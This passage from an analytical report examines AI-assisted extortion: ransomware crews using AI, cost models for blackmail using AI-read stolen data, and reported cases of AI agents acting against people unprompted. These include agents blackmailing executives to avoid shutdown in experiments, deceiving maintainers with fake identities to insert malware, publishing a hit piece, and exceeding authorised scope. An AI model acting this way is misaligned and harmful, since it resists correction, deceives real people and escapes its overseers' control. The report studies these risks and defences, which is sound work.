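The Israeli case should count as separate from Aur0ra's attacks until Gambit or someone else explicitly links them. Neither Israel National News nor NEWSru's summary mentions Aur0ra. Gambit uncovered both cases, and the attackers in both spoke Russian. Gambit had also identified a second cluster of eight victims, some of them in Israel, which it linked to an Aur0ra operator with medium confidence. But a shared language and a shared investigator are weak evidence for attribution, especially since Gambit studies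 many Russian-speaking criminals' servers and, being based in Tel Aviv, would naturally find Israeli victims.

One of the Gambit researchers recommended good backups as a defence, but backups would not have helped much here, because the attackers reportedly demanded payment to keep the files private.

### Finding more to threaten with

Other groups have used AI to strengthen their position before bargaining begins. *Ransomware Uses AI to Amp Up Negotiations* (Uren, 2026) describes one of them, FulcrumSec, using research by the security company GuidePoint. FulcrumSec is a data-extortion group that started around September 2025 and says it has had 25 victims. It breaks in through simple weaknesses such as exposed passwords and unpatched software, and uses AI mainly to analyse the data it steals.

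In June 2026 FulcrumSec claimed to have stolen more than 700,000 files, totaling 1.3 terabytes, from the drug company Novo Nordisk. It said that a team of AI agents had examined the company's private AI models for drug discovery, and that the stolen data could save a competitor three to five years of development. Its opening demand was $25 million. These are the extortionists' own claims, and they had an incentive to exaggerate the value of the files. Still, few criminals could have assessed such material without AI or a pharmacologist's help.

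FulcrumSec also sends polished reports on its thefts to journalists and researchers, which puts outside pressure on the victim. After stealing data from the technology company Avnet, it boasted that it had used a key belonging to Avnet to pay for ChatGPT's summary of the data. GuidePoint believes DragonForce uses language models for a different kind of pressure. That group has told victims it employs lawyers, to suggest that it understands their legal exposure.

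Uren concludes that technically minded criminals use AI to hack, while sophisticated ones use it to negotiate. He says FulcrumSec and DragonForce sometimes get paid, but solo hackers who used AI to break into many organisations then struggled to make money. One of these hackers was behind the Mexican government breaches, and another, in Ethiopia, had hacked at least 14 companies.

Aur0ra does not fit this distinction neatly, because it used agents for hacking and did collect ransoms. Uren's examples also include an AI-driven campaign to steal logins, linked to the INC and Lynx crews. He reads this as an attempt to make up for less frequent payments with more victims. A crew's income is the number of victims multiplied by the share who pay and the average payment, and AI can raise any of the three. The solo hackers lacked a leak site, a negotiation portal and a name that victims could look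 up, and their models did not provide these.

### "Vibe extortion"

Even an attacker who lacks basic skills can use a language model to sound professional. In February 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a criminal who had a model write an extortion strategy with deadlines and pressure tactics. Infosecurity Magazine's *Low-Skilled Cybercriminals Use AI to Perform "Vibe Extortion" Attacks* reports that the criminal then recorded a video threat in bed, visibly drunk, reading the model's text word for word from a screen.

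Unit 42 calls this vibe extortion and thinks AI made the attacker look "professional enough to be dangerous". Here, the video seems to have undone much of that effect. The script could meet the first of Lonergan and Poznansky's four conditions for coercion, a clear statement of the demand and the consequences. It could also describe a capability the attacker didn't have and promise to end the matter after payment, but it couldn't give the victim reason to believe either. Unit 42 also found that the threat lacked technical depth.

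A script like this could work better in writing. A victim who receives a competent letter can't see who sent it, and might pay someone who never had the files if they don't ask for a sample.

### Who paid

Aur0ra's affiliate was paid, while the accounts of the Israeli case, the 3AM attack and the drunken extortionist report no payment. CloudSEK used a key inside the encryption program to read the record of a finished negotiation, which began with a demand and a deadline for publication and ended in a settlement. The wallet the operator named for payment held 7 bitcoin when CloudSEK looked, which CloudSEK thinks more likely came from several victims than from one. TRM Labs identified two confirmed payments to Aur0ra and two more that probably came from other victims.

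CloudSEK mentions no use of AI in that negotiation and refuses to identify the victim, so outsiders cannot tell whether an agent had worked in the victim's network. Reuters notes that a listing on the leak site typically means the hackers asked for a ransom and failed to get it. This suggests that the three listed victims whose networks Aur0ra's agents had taken over did not pay.

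## Blackmail of individuals from their stolen data

The payroll company's attackers could also have taken its ninety employees' mailboxes. One employee may be hiding gambling debts, and another an affair with a colleague. But a blackmailer would have to read thousands of messages per person to find out who had a secret. Two days of this labor costs more than many employees could pay, whereas a company's ransom can cover weeks of it. Extortionists therefore mostly attacked institutions, or threatened individuals in ways that required no reading.

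Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, describe this as a choice between breadth and depth. An attacker could do the same simple thing to a million people or study one valuable target closely, but could hardly ever do both. The team, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and two universities, argues that language models remove the need to choose. (Nicholas Carlini also worked on Anthropic's later tests of Mythos Preview.)

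Ordinary ransomware can be used against almost anyone, since nearly everyone wants their files back. But it often fails against people who have backups or keep everything in the cloud. Carlini and colleagues think most people would pay more to protect something other than access to their files, and that an AI model could find out what that is by reading their messages and looking at their photos.

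They also argue that a model's mistakes matter little to criminals, because if one attempt in ten fails when the model invents something, the attacker's income falls by only a tenth. This is true of a search for passwords, but a blackmailer who accuses someone of an affair that never happened won't be paid and has also alerted the victim to the break-in.

### The Enron test

The team's main test used about half a million emails to and from 150 employees of the energy company Enron. They sorted the emails by employee, gave each set to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and asked it to describe everyone the employee wrote to. One trader discussed groceries with a woman who appeared to be his wife and arranged secret meetings with a female colleague. The model combined these clues, which a keyword search could not have done, and concluded that he was having an affair. The researchers say this is correct.

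The paper says this happened "without any human intervention", and Claude did read the emails on its own. But the prompt didn't mention blackmail, so a person or another program had to pick the affair out of 150 descriptions. The paper also doesn't count the secrets Claude missed or the affairs it wrongly alleged. And because the emails have been public since 2002, Claude may have seen them, or articles about them, in training.

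Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet could reliably find the affair, and using it to process all the emails would have cost several thousand dollars. A total of $3,000 would be $20 per employee, slightly less than the $25 per scan that the retailers' attacker later paid. But the paper reports only one affair, so the cost per reported affair would be the full $3,000.

### Photos, recordings and small programs

The numbers were firmer for simpler searches, such as those for passwords. A conventional tool from Google found just over 300 passwords in the Enron emails, and a little under 70 per cent of its hits were correct. A language model found over 600, with more than 95 per cent correct. The conventional search cost $1.50 and the model $60 to $100. The researchers estimated that the model was worth using if a password was worth more than 40 cents.

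The model's advantage was larger in some other languages. When Carlini and colleagues translated 1,000 of the documents, the conventional tool found only 21 passwords in the Arabic, Bengali and Mandarin versions. The model's count varied by no more than 6 per cent between languages, so a blackmailer would not need to know the victims' language.

One of the researchers also supplied 540 photos he had taken with his phone in 2024. An open model described each photo, and Claude summarised the descriptions. This revealed his relatives' identities, dates of birth, addresses and professions, as well as medical information from a scanned invoice. The team doesn't claim that this one phone is typical.

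A Google model searched about 23 hours of Enron's recorded phone calls and meetings and found three conversations that clearly incriminated the company. In one, the speakers planned a power outage and invented a reason for it. The search cost at most $15. A model found 708 genuine social security numbers in 83,741 scanned pages about the Kennedy assassination, while conventional tools found 142. The researchers had to give that model a false reason for the task, and it still refused to transcribe 1,067 images.

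An untargeted search worked badly. A model searched a million random images from the web and flagged 210 as financially sensitive, but only 12 of those were. At an estimated one cent per image, each of the 12 cost more than $800 to find. Searching one person's phone works much better, but the attacker has to get into it first.

Carlini and colleagues tested one way to gain access to personal data by having Claude 3.7 Sonnet check 200 little-used browser extensions for flaws. It reported 54 flaws, of which 19 were real and three were serious. The check cost $270, but models at the time could not build the exploits. In another test, a model that already had the login data for a test Facebook account easily read the account's messages and photos.

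The paper describes these attacks as "likely still too expensive to be profitable" but predicts that this will soon change, because the price of a given level of performance had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 in three years. By July 2026, AISI's runs of 100 million tokens with DeepSeek's open model cost an estimated $1.19 each. Agents reread much of the same text, which makes these runs cheaper than reading the same amount of new email, but the Enron estimate is probably still out of date.

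### The economics of a small target

An attacker's average profit from each person they try to blackmail is

profit per target = (chance of access × chance of payment × amount) − cost

Here the chance of payment is the chance that a person pays once the attacker has broken into their account, so it depends partly on whether the account contains anything usable for blackmail. The cost is an average over everyone the attacker targets, including people whose accounts the attacker fails to break into.

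The numbers in this example are invented. An attacker spends $1 on each attempt to open an account, and one attempt in ten succeeds. One in 20 of the people whose accounts are opened eventually pays, so there is one payment for every 200 people targeted. Having a person read the opened accounts at $200 each adds $20 to the cost per target, while having a model read them at $5 each adds 50 cents.

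| Who reads the account | Cost per target | Smallest payment that covers the cost | Profit per target if victims pay $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person, for $200 | $21.00 | $4,200 | −$16.00 |
| A model, for $5 | $1.50 | $300 | $3.50 |
| A cheaper model, for 50 cents | $1.05 | $210 | $3.95 |

With the $5 model, blackmailing people who can pay only $1,000 becomes profitable. A profit of $3.50 per target would total $35,000 across 10,000 targets. The even cheaper model helps attackers much less, because by then most of the cost comes from getting into the accounts. A company that would pay $500,000 was already worth attacking when a person had to read the stolen data.

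Bargaining also takes time. Suppose the $5 model finds something usable in half of the opened accounts, and a person then spends an hour, worth $20, bargaining with each of those victims. This adds $1 to the cost per target and raises the smallest worthwhile payment from $300 to $500. An attacker could avoid this expense by using a model for the bargaining too.

Raz and colleagues similarly predict that automation will make smaller victims profitable for ransomware gangs. They write that average payouts had passed $2 million by 2025 because gangs favoured large victims.

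AI may do less to raise the chance of payment. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), experts judged that better-written messages would hardly help ransomware crews. They put the usual payment rate at about 30 per cent and thought it depended mainly on the victim's finances, backups, insurance and policies. But backups and insurance don't help someone who is being blackmailed over an affair. A model could make that person more likely to pay by finding a more damaging secret, even if it wrote no better than a human.

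Defences change different terms of the formula:

| Defence | Term it changes |
|---|---|
| Unique passwords and multi-factor authentication | Lowers the chance of access |
| Detecting programs that run a model on the device or send out many files | Lowers the chance that access yields the data |
| Keeping intimate pictures out of online accounts | Lowers the chance of payment, because there is less to find |
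| Support for victims and advice not to pay | Lowers the chance of payment |
| Closing the accounts that collect the money | Lowers the amount that reaches the attacker |
| Monitoring by AI developers | Raises the cost, unless the attacker uses an open model |
| Backups | None, if the threat is exposure |

In the example with the $5 model, better passwords that cut the chance of access from 10 to 2 per cent would raise the smallest worthwhile payment from $300 to $1,100. Blackmailing many people would again be unprofitable.

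### Cases that begin with a break-in

Anthropic's August 2025 report describes the closest real example of a model being used to analyze individuals. A user of a Russian-language hacking forum connected Claude to stealer logs, the records that data-stealing malware collects from infected computers. Claude sorted the websites each victim had visited into categories such as social media and games, ranked them by number of visits and built a profile of the person's habits.

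Anthropic expected such profiles to help criminals choose victims for later attacks, but it reported no blackmail. The user was showing off the method on the forum, and Anthropic could not see what other criminals did with it. A list of visited websites also reveals less than a mailbox. For example, it might show that someone visits a dating site, but not whether their spouse knows.

The GTG-2002 operator's plans, as Anthropic reconstructed them, included extorting individual donors, but Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone tried.

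News Anyway's *FBI Sextortion Warning* (2026) reports on an FBI alert of 10 August about criminals who take over social media and other personal accounts to steal intimate images. They get in by cracking leaked passwords or posing as a platform's support staff. They then post the images on the dark web with the victim's name, phone number and other details, and criminals use this material for sextortion, which is blackmail with sexual images.

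News Anyway's account of the alert doesn't mention AI. A person can recognise an intimate photo at a glance, so these criminals need much less help from a model than someone searching an inbox for evidence of an affair.

### Cases that need only a photograph

Most sextortion requires no break-in. Typically, the victim sends pictures to someone who seems interested in a relationship, and that person then threatens to publish them. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts more than 75,000 submissions about sextortion to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) in 2025.

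The roughly 64,000 submissions that gave an age reported losses of $44 million, or about $690 per submission. The average was about $115 for victims under 20 and $2,400 for those aged 60 or over. Many of these people presumably paid nothing, so the average loss among those who did pay was probably higher. Blackmail for small sums was already common without an automated way to read victims' mail. The labour problem Carlini and colleagues describe applies when an attacker has to search for secrets, whereas in these cases the victim hands over the material.

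Financial sextortion of minors seems to be growing. A US child-protection centre had received more than 40,000 reports of it by August of the year AP and FRONTLINE investigated the crime, compared with 50,000 in the whole previous year. The FBI has traced many cases to Nigeria, where blackmail scripts circulate openly. Dozens of young victims have died by suicide.

Blackmailers can also use AI image generators to turn an ordinary photo into an explicit one, then demand money or real intimate images. KIRO 7's *FBI warning about AI-based sexual exploitation scams* reports that FBI agents in Seattle had seen a "massive uptick" in the use of AI to sexually exploit children, though the agents gave no count of such cases.

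Mondaq's *AI-Powered Sextortion* retells a case from the *Wall Street Journal* in which a blackmailer added several members of a family, including a teenager, to a group chat and posted apparently fake explicit images of a relative. The blackmailer had used public social media photos and had worked out who was related to whom with AI tools. In the formula, the chance of access is close to one for anyone with public photos.

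The victim knows that the picture is fake but can't be sure that everyone else will. Paying gives little protection, however, because the blackmailer can always make another picture from the same photo. In the earlier inequality, the chance of exposure after payment (q) is therefore hardly lower than the chance after refusal (p), so the victim should pay almost nothing. The FBI advises against paying at all.

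The best available figure on AI in extortion comes from the FBI's IC3, which received 89,129 extortion complaints in 2025. Of these, 1,764, or 2 per cent, mentioned AI, and they accounted for $2.9 million of the $122.5 million in losses. The 1,764 complaints cover fake images, AI-written messages and other uses, which the FBI doesn't count separately. IC3 uses "AI Related" as a tracking label that can be selected only after another crime type. The figure probably misses many cases, because a victim who doesn't recognise a fake profile or a machine-written threat is unlikely to mention AI. The FBI has no comparable figures for 2023 and 2024, so the data can't show a trend.

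AI may also take over some of the work of winning a victim's trust. Anthropic found a Telegram bot with more than 10,000 monthly users that offered several models to romance scammers and advertised Claude for its emotional intelligence. Anthropic did not report any sextortion by the bot's users, but similar conversations could be used to obtain sexual pictures.

### Threats to employees and their families

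An employee who could pay a blackmailer only $1,000 may be able to approve a much larger company payment or hand over a password. The amount in the formula then depends on what the employer has, and even paying a person to read the stolen data might be worthwhile. Mondaq warns that blackmailers may threaten to post explicit images of an employee where customers will see them, and demand money from the employer. The images can be fake, so this too can work without a break-in.

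Attackers who have stolen a company's data can often find employees' home addresses and private phone numbers in its personnel files. The security company Semperis has surveyed firms about threats to their staff. The Korean group that allegedly hacked with AI's help hired callers to pressure its victims' employees, but nobody has reported that a model chose which employees to call or searched their private messages for something to use against them.

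### How often it has happened

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case in which a criminal had a model search a person's private files for a secret and then blackmailed that person with it. Criminals such as GTG-2002 and FulcrumSec have used material found by AI against companies. In the Israeli case, the stolen files included senior executives' personal information, but the hackers made their demand to the company.

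*Are large language models worth it?* (Carlini, 2025) still described tailored blackmail as something for the future. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), Carlini thinks it very likely that everyone has done something a blackmailer could use. The Enron test provides little support for this, since the paper reports one affair among 150 people. But the model was asked only about relationships, and people probably keep more secrets on their phones than in their work email.

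The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried. Someone who has paid to keep a secret won't want to publicise it, and the FBI notes that shame and fear often stop sextortion victims from asking for help. Victims also can't tell whether a person or a model read their messages. An AI developer might notice this use of its model in its logs, but not if the criminal runs an open model.

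The absence of public cases is better evidence against a large campaign than a small one. If one victim in a hundred told the police or a journalist enough for the case to become public, a campaign with ten victims would remain hidden about nine times in ten, while one with a thousand would almost certainly be discovered. Even then, the public might learn only that someone had stolen private messages and used them for blackmail. Unless investigators recovered the blackmailer's records, such cases could be among the FBI's 89,129 extortion complaints without anyone knowing that a model had found the secrets.

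## AI agents that pressured people without being told to

In every campaign described so far, a person wanted something from the victim and used AI to get it. But AI agents have also threatened, deceived or publicly attacked people without being asked. The best-known examples come from an experiment about an affair at work.

### The Agentic Misalignment experiments

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a system card, a document describing how a developer tested a new model. In one test, Anthropic gave the model emails implying that another AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. According to the passage quoted by Willison, in *Agentic Misalignment*, the model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

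A month later, Lynch and colleagues (2025) published *Agentic Misalignment*, an Anthropic study of 16 models from several developers. In its main scenario, the model works as an email agent at a fictional company. It reads emails showing that an executive plans to shut it down that afternoon, and others revealing that he is having an affair. Nobody has mentioned blackmail. A run counts as blackmail if the agent uses the affair to try to stop the shutdown.

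Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. The range of 79 to 96 per cent covers only these five models, each from a different developer, although *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) gives it for all 16. Some of the others blackmailed far less often. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini misread the original scenario, and in an adapted version o3 resorted to blackmail in 9 per cent of runs and o4-mini in 1 per cent.

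Lynch and colleagues also tested versions in which the company's new strategy conflicted with the goal in the agent's instructions, and others in which the agent only faced replacement. Either situation could lead to blackmail. Direct orders not to cause harm made blackmail less common, but models often disobeyed them.

Models blackmailed more often when their written reasoning treated the scenario as real. Claude Opus 4 did so in 55 per cent of runs where it wrote that the scenario was real and in under 7 per cent of runs where it wrote that it was a test. The experiment did not control which belief the model held, so the belief may not have caused the difference. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that models blackmail only when they recognise a test.

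Critics called the scenario contrived. The agent finds the shutdown plan and the affair within a few emails, has only hours to act, and has nobody to appeal to. Lynch and colleagues conceded much of this. They had limited the options so that a model had to choose between failing and causing harm, and they knew of no such behaviour in real use.

In a follow-up experiment with ten models, giving the agent an independently governed channel for raising concerns cut the blackmail rate from 38.73 to 1.21 per cent, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?*. Most of the blackmail therefore depended on the agent having no better option. A rate of 1.21 per cent would still matter to a company that runs thousands of agents, if those agents ever faced a similar situation.

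These experiments measure whether a model makes a threat, not whether the threat would work. The simulated threat has a clear demand and a deadline, and the agent has the evidence. But the executive can switch off the agent, which a ransomware victim can't do to an attacker. An agent that is no longer running can't send an email, so he may doubt that it would carry out the threat unless it had scheduled the message in advance. If he gives in, the agent keeps the evidence and can use it the next time someone wants to replace it. In the earlier inequality, p is therefore low and q is high, and both weaken the threat.

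### Replications with 2026 models

*Narration-of-Thought* (June 2026) reported a replication of the blackmail scenario and of another in which an agent could send confidential files to a competitor, to test a way of prompting models to reason about ethics before they act. The researchers had predicted that the method would reduce harmful actions, but the models took few even without it. Every model refused to leak the files, with or without the method. In the blackmail scenario, the models mostly refused or hedged, and many of the hedges were refusals cut off by the length limit.

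This could mean that newer models are safer, or that the scenarios are no longer a good test. Lynch and colleagues' scenarios had been public for a year, so developers could train against them and models could recognise them. *Narration-of-Thought* calls for harder, less public scenarios. A month later, AISI accidentally found a much less artificial case.

### Nineteen unsanctioned actions in AISI's tests

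In July 2026, AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one. It gave the AI agents open internet access to download tools and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 actions against real people and organisations that the institute had not authorised, in 10 of 122 runs.

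| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The nine Mythos 5 runs were not independent. One agent took most of the 19 actions as part of a sustained effort. An agent also left public messages offering to collaborate, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

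In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the code. When a member of the public identified the malware, the agent rewrote the code's history and claimed that the malicious part was an accident. It also arranged more fake endorsements and timed them to look independent, according to The Record, but the maintainer refused to approve the code.

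The agent also sent messages and files to other people to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. One recipient grew suspicious and opened the code in an isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it thought several attempts had nearly succeeded and that human vigilance had stopped them.

This was deception and social pressure, but not coercion in Schelling's sense. The crowd of supporters pressuring the maintainer was fake, and the agent didn't threaten to harm him if he refused.

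AISI attributes the behaviour partly to its own test. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. OpenAI adds that the prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not explain how they could use the internet. AISI had not thought it necessary to forbid the agents from deceiving real people.

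AISI says the evidence is mixed on whether the agent understood that the people were real. Anthropic's own review, summarised in Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), found Mythos 5 "very difficult to shift" from the attack, even after the model was told that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real developers. This doesn't settle what the agent believed, because a model that suspects a test might treat such a message as part of the test. But it suggests that a warning during the attack might not have stopped the agent. Anthropic says its newer models are less likely to act this way.

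### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to Matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. The agent replied with a link to a blog post that accused him of prejudice (Willison, 2026, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*). The post, quoted in 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, claimed that he rejected the change because he had decided that AI agents "aren't welcome contributors".

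The agent's anonymous operator came forward later that month and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. Shambaugh, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, reproduces the operator's statement. The operator had told the agent to fix bugs in scientific software, blog often about its work and handle replies by itself. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually told it to respond without asking. The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before publication. (One clause literally says that the operator did tell the agent what to say, presumably a slip for "didn't".)

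The operator also shared the file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a programming "God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, stand its ground when it was right, and push back against bullying by people or AIs. Other instructions were not to be an asshole or leak private information. None called for attacks on critics. The agent could edit the file and may have written some of the wording.

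Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote and published the post without instruction or approval, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that a person was posing as an AI. He points to the speed of the research, the invented facts and the machine-like style, which contrasts with the operator's misspelled statement. The agent also worked for 59 hours without a long break, from the code request to a later apology.

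Most of this is evidence that a model wrote the post, but not that it did so unprompted, since a one-line order could have produced the same text just as quickly. The only public logs are of the agent's activity on GitHub, the site that hosts the code, so the claim that nobody gave such an order rests mainly on statements by the operator and the agent. 404 Media is sceptical of claims about autonomous agents in general, partly because people had clearly written many posts on Moltbook, a social network supposedly for agents.

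The operator probably didn't order this attack, but gave the agent a blog, a combative character and standing permission to answer critics without review, and left it running for six days afterward. The operator therefore bears a good deal of responsibility even if Shambaugh's preferred explanation is right. Shambaugh also notes that exactly how autonomous the agent was makes little difference to future targets, because someone could deliberately set up an agent to do the same thing.

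Shambaugh believes the agent was trying to shame him into accepting its code. If so, publishing the post weakened its leverage, because he could no longer avoid the harm by giving in unless the agent offered to withdraw the post or threatened to write more. A private message with a draft of the post and a deadline would have been closer to blackmail.

### Two attacks on software and servers

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and ran code on its production systems. The Tom's Guide article *AI agents are going rogue* reports that no person ordered the attack and that the agents were trying to complete their tasks.

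A supply-chain attack reaches its targets through software they trust. In a simulated test that AISI reported in September, GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

### What would turn these pieces into a campaign

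None of these cases was a coercion campaign by an AI system. The table shows which parts each one had.

| Case | Damaging private information | Threat tied to a demand | Real target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic Misalignment | Yes, planted by the researchers | Yes | No |
| AISI's July runs | None reported | No, fake supporters instead | Yes |
| Attack on Shambaugh | None reported | No, the agent published at once | Yes |
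| Hugging Face | None reported | None reported | Yes |
| Astra in simulation | None reported | None reported | No |

An agent would need a reason to coerce someone before starting a campaign of its own. The most likely reason is that a person's decision is blocking its task, as happened to the AISI agent when the maintainer refused its code, and to Rathbun. Neither agent was seeking money. An agent that only needs someone to approve a change or cancel a replacement doesn't need a payment address, so it avoids one of the practical difficulties of crime.

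The agent would also need leverage. In Anthropic's experiment, the affair was in emails the agent had to read anyway. The AISI agent had to look up information about the maintainers from outside, but it might have found a secret if it had broken into a maintainer's mailbox. Models have separately shown they can do much of this. Claude found an affair in the Enron emails, and by December Astra could take over a hardened simulated network with no human defenders, as Help Net Security reported.

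The agent would then have to maintain the threat while the victim thought it over, which might take days. Many agents start each session with no memory of the last one and rely on stored notes. Rathbun's personality file described it as working this way. The AISI agents reused each other's accounts, which shows that an attack can continue after a single run ends. But a victim has little reason to trust a promise of silence from an agent that may not remember making it, or whose successor can find the same files.

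Finally, the agent would have to stay switched on. AISI ended all its runs within an hour of the alert. Shambaugh could not ask Rathbun's operator to shut the agent down until the operator came forward. The operator had also switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent did. A threat from an agent with an unknown operator is therefore more serious than one from an office assistant that the IT department can turn off.

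A rough calculation shows why people can accept the same evidence and disagree about the danger. Suppose companies run a billion agent sessions a year. A person's decision blocks the agent's task in one session in 1,000, and the agent has seen something damaging about that person in one in 100 of those. Both conditions would then be met in 10,000 sessions a year. Agents would make about 3,900 threats in those sessions at the follow-up experiment's original rate of 38.73 per cent, and about 120 with the escalation channel.

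The first three numbers are invented, and the laboratory rates are probably too high for ordinary work, where an agent usually has other options. There would be hardly any threats if an obstructive person and a damaging secret almost never appeared together, and more if companies gave agents more access and longer tasks. Even 3,900 threats would mostly be single emails, not planned campaigns.

### Test design, configuration and imitation

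Industry critics blame many such incidents on security lapses at the companies that build the models, according to the Associated Press. Google, Meta and Anthropic traced incidents of their own to test environments that were mistakenly connected to the internet, Tom's Guide reports. AISI likewise acknowledges that the design of its test enabled the July attacks to some degree.

An incident in October 2026 fits this explanation well. The research company Trajectory Labs asked agents for the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, and repeatedly told them never to give up. About 40 agents then probed the website of Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark in question. Agents also posed as Epoch AI staff and sent its employees 487 messages in three hours. This account comes from AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a secondhand source. It says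 that Trajectory Labs identified the model as Gemini 4 Argon but that Epoch AI could not confirm this. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents recognised the copy and returned to the real one, so mistaking the real site for a simulation evidently wasn't why those agents attacked it.

*AI breaks through to the other side* (Mawson, 2026) reports that Jacqui Muller, a researcher at Belgium Campus iTversity, thinks models mimic harmful human behaviour to complete their tasks and do not escape their test environments on purpose. This may well be right, since their training text contains plenty of blackmail. But it explains only where the behaviour comes from, not how often it will occur, and a threat made in imitation is no less harmful to the executive who receives it. Muller worries most that an agent could find weaknesses and combine methods of attack without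 a person directing each step.

Test design explains much of the misbehaviour, but some of it persisted after researchers improved the tests. AISI rewrote its instructions to Astra to say that only certain local parts of the environment were in scope, and the model still occasionally carried out complete attacks on simulated internet targets. It often asked for permission first. Help Net Security reports that an automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and that it sometimes took this as approval even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. This is partly a flaw in the test, but real operators give similar instructions, as when Rathbun's operator told the agent to respond without asking.

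AISI concluded from its July incident that such behaviour could become more common as models become more capable and accessible, but it did not predict that agents will run coercion campaigns. Shambaugh goes further and argues that personalised harassment by AI is already "cheap to produce, hard to trace, and effective". His case supports the first two claims better than the third, since one incident can't show how often such attacks work. Before the release, OpenAI described unauthorised action and criminal misuse as the two main routes to severe harm from a model at Astra's Critical level.

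OpenAI nevertheless considers Astra its best-aligned model, the one that most reliably does what its users and developers intend. The company built a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, that gave models difficult or impossible tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authorised scope in 48 per cent of cases and Astra in none. AISI's simulation ranked the two models the other way round, with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 29.2 per cent for Astra.

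Both results can be correct, because the tests used different tasks. OpenAI knew which failure it wanted to prevent and had a commercial interest in a good result. AISI had no model to sell, but it ran Astra without the filters that normally block such attacks. It also warned that a model might behave differently if it noticed signs of a simulation. The LessWrong essay *GPT-6 Astra* interprets some of Astra's apparently better behaviour as a warning sign. A model that had learned to recognise the situations its developer checks would also score zero on OpenAI's test, so that score is weak evidence of how Astra would behave in situations nobody had thought to test.

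## Ransom payments: how much is paid and what a ban would change

A growing share of ransomware victims refuse to pay. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* reports that Chainalysis, which analyses cryptocurrency transactions, traced about $820 million in payments to ransomware groups in 2025. That was 8 per cent less than in 2024, although the groups claimed 50 per cent more victims. Chainalysis expects the total to reach about $900 million, level with 2024, as it identifies more payments. Even then, the groups would have earned about a third less per claimed victim than in 2024.

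### How many victims pay

Estimates of the share of victims who pay range from 9 to 59 per cent, mainly because they cover different victims. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) covers clients of a company that helps victims respond to attacks. Sophos (2026) and Semperis' *Ransomware Risk Report* rely on surveys of organisations that attackers have hit. DCOD's *Ransomware : moins de 10 % des victimes paient la rançon* (2026) summarises Ransomnews' count of cases in which the victim's decision became public.

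| Source | Victims covered | Period | Share that paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomnews | Those whose decision became public | January to August 2026 | Just under 9% |
| Coveware | Its own clients | April to June 2026 | 19% |
| Chainalysis | Depends on the attacks that criminals claim | 2025 | 28% |
| Sophos | Organisations whose data attackers encrypted | 2026 survey | 48% |
| Semperis | Organisations with at least one successful attack | 2026 survey | 59% |

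The Ransomnews figure is probably too low, since companies that pay for silence rarely announce it. The Semperis figure overstates how often an attack leads to payment, because 69 per cent of the respondents reported several attacks in a year, and those who paid after only one of them still counted as having paid.

Most of these sources show a decline in payment rates. Coveware's rate was 23 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, according to TechRadar's *The end of ransomware?*, and reached a record low of 19 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) reports that the rate then rose slightly, but nearly 80 per cent of incidents still ended without a payment. Semperis's rate fell from 78 per cent in 2024 to 69 and then 59 per cent.

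Chainalysis found a much steeper fall, from 63.8 per cent in 2024 to 28.8 per cent in 2025, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*. Exaggerated claims by criminals may explain some of the fall. Arete, an incident response firm, told Chainalysis that several groups had reposted old victims or copied them from other groups' sites (*Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate*, 2026). Sophos's payment rate, by contrast, has stayed close to its four-year average of 50 per cent. Organisations that lose access to their data apparently still pay about as often as before.

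Ransom payments vary too much from quarter to quarter to show a trend. Among Coveware's clients, the average payment fell from $1.88 million to $1.03 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, while the median rose from $150,000 to $400,000.

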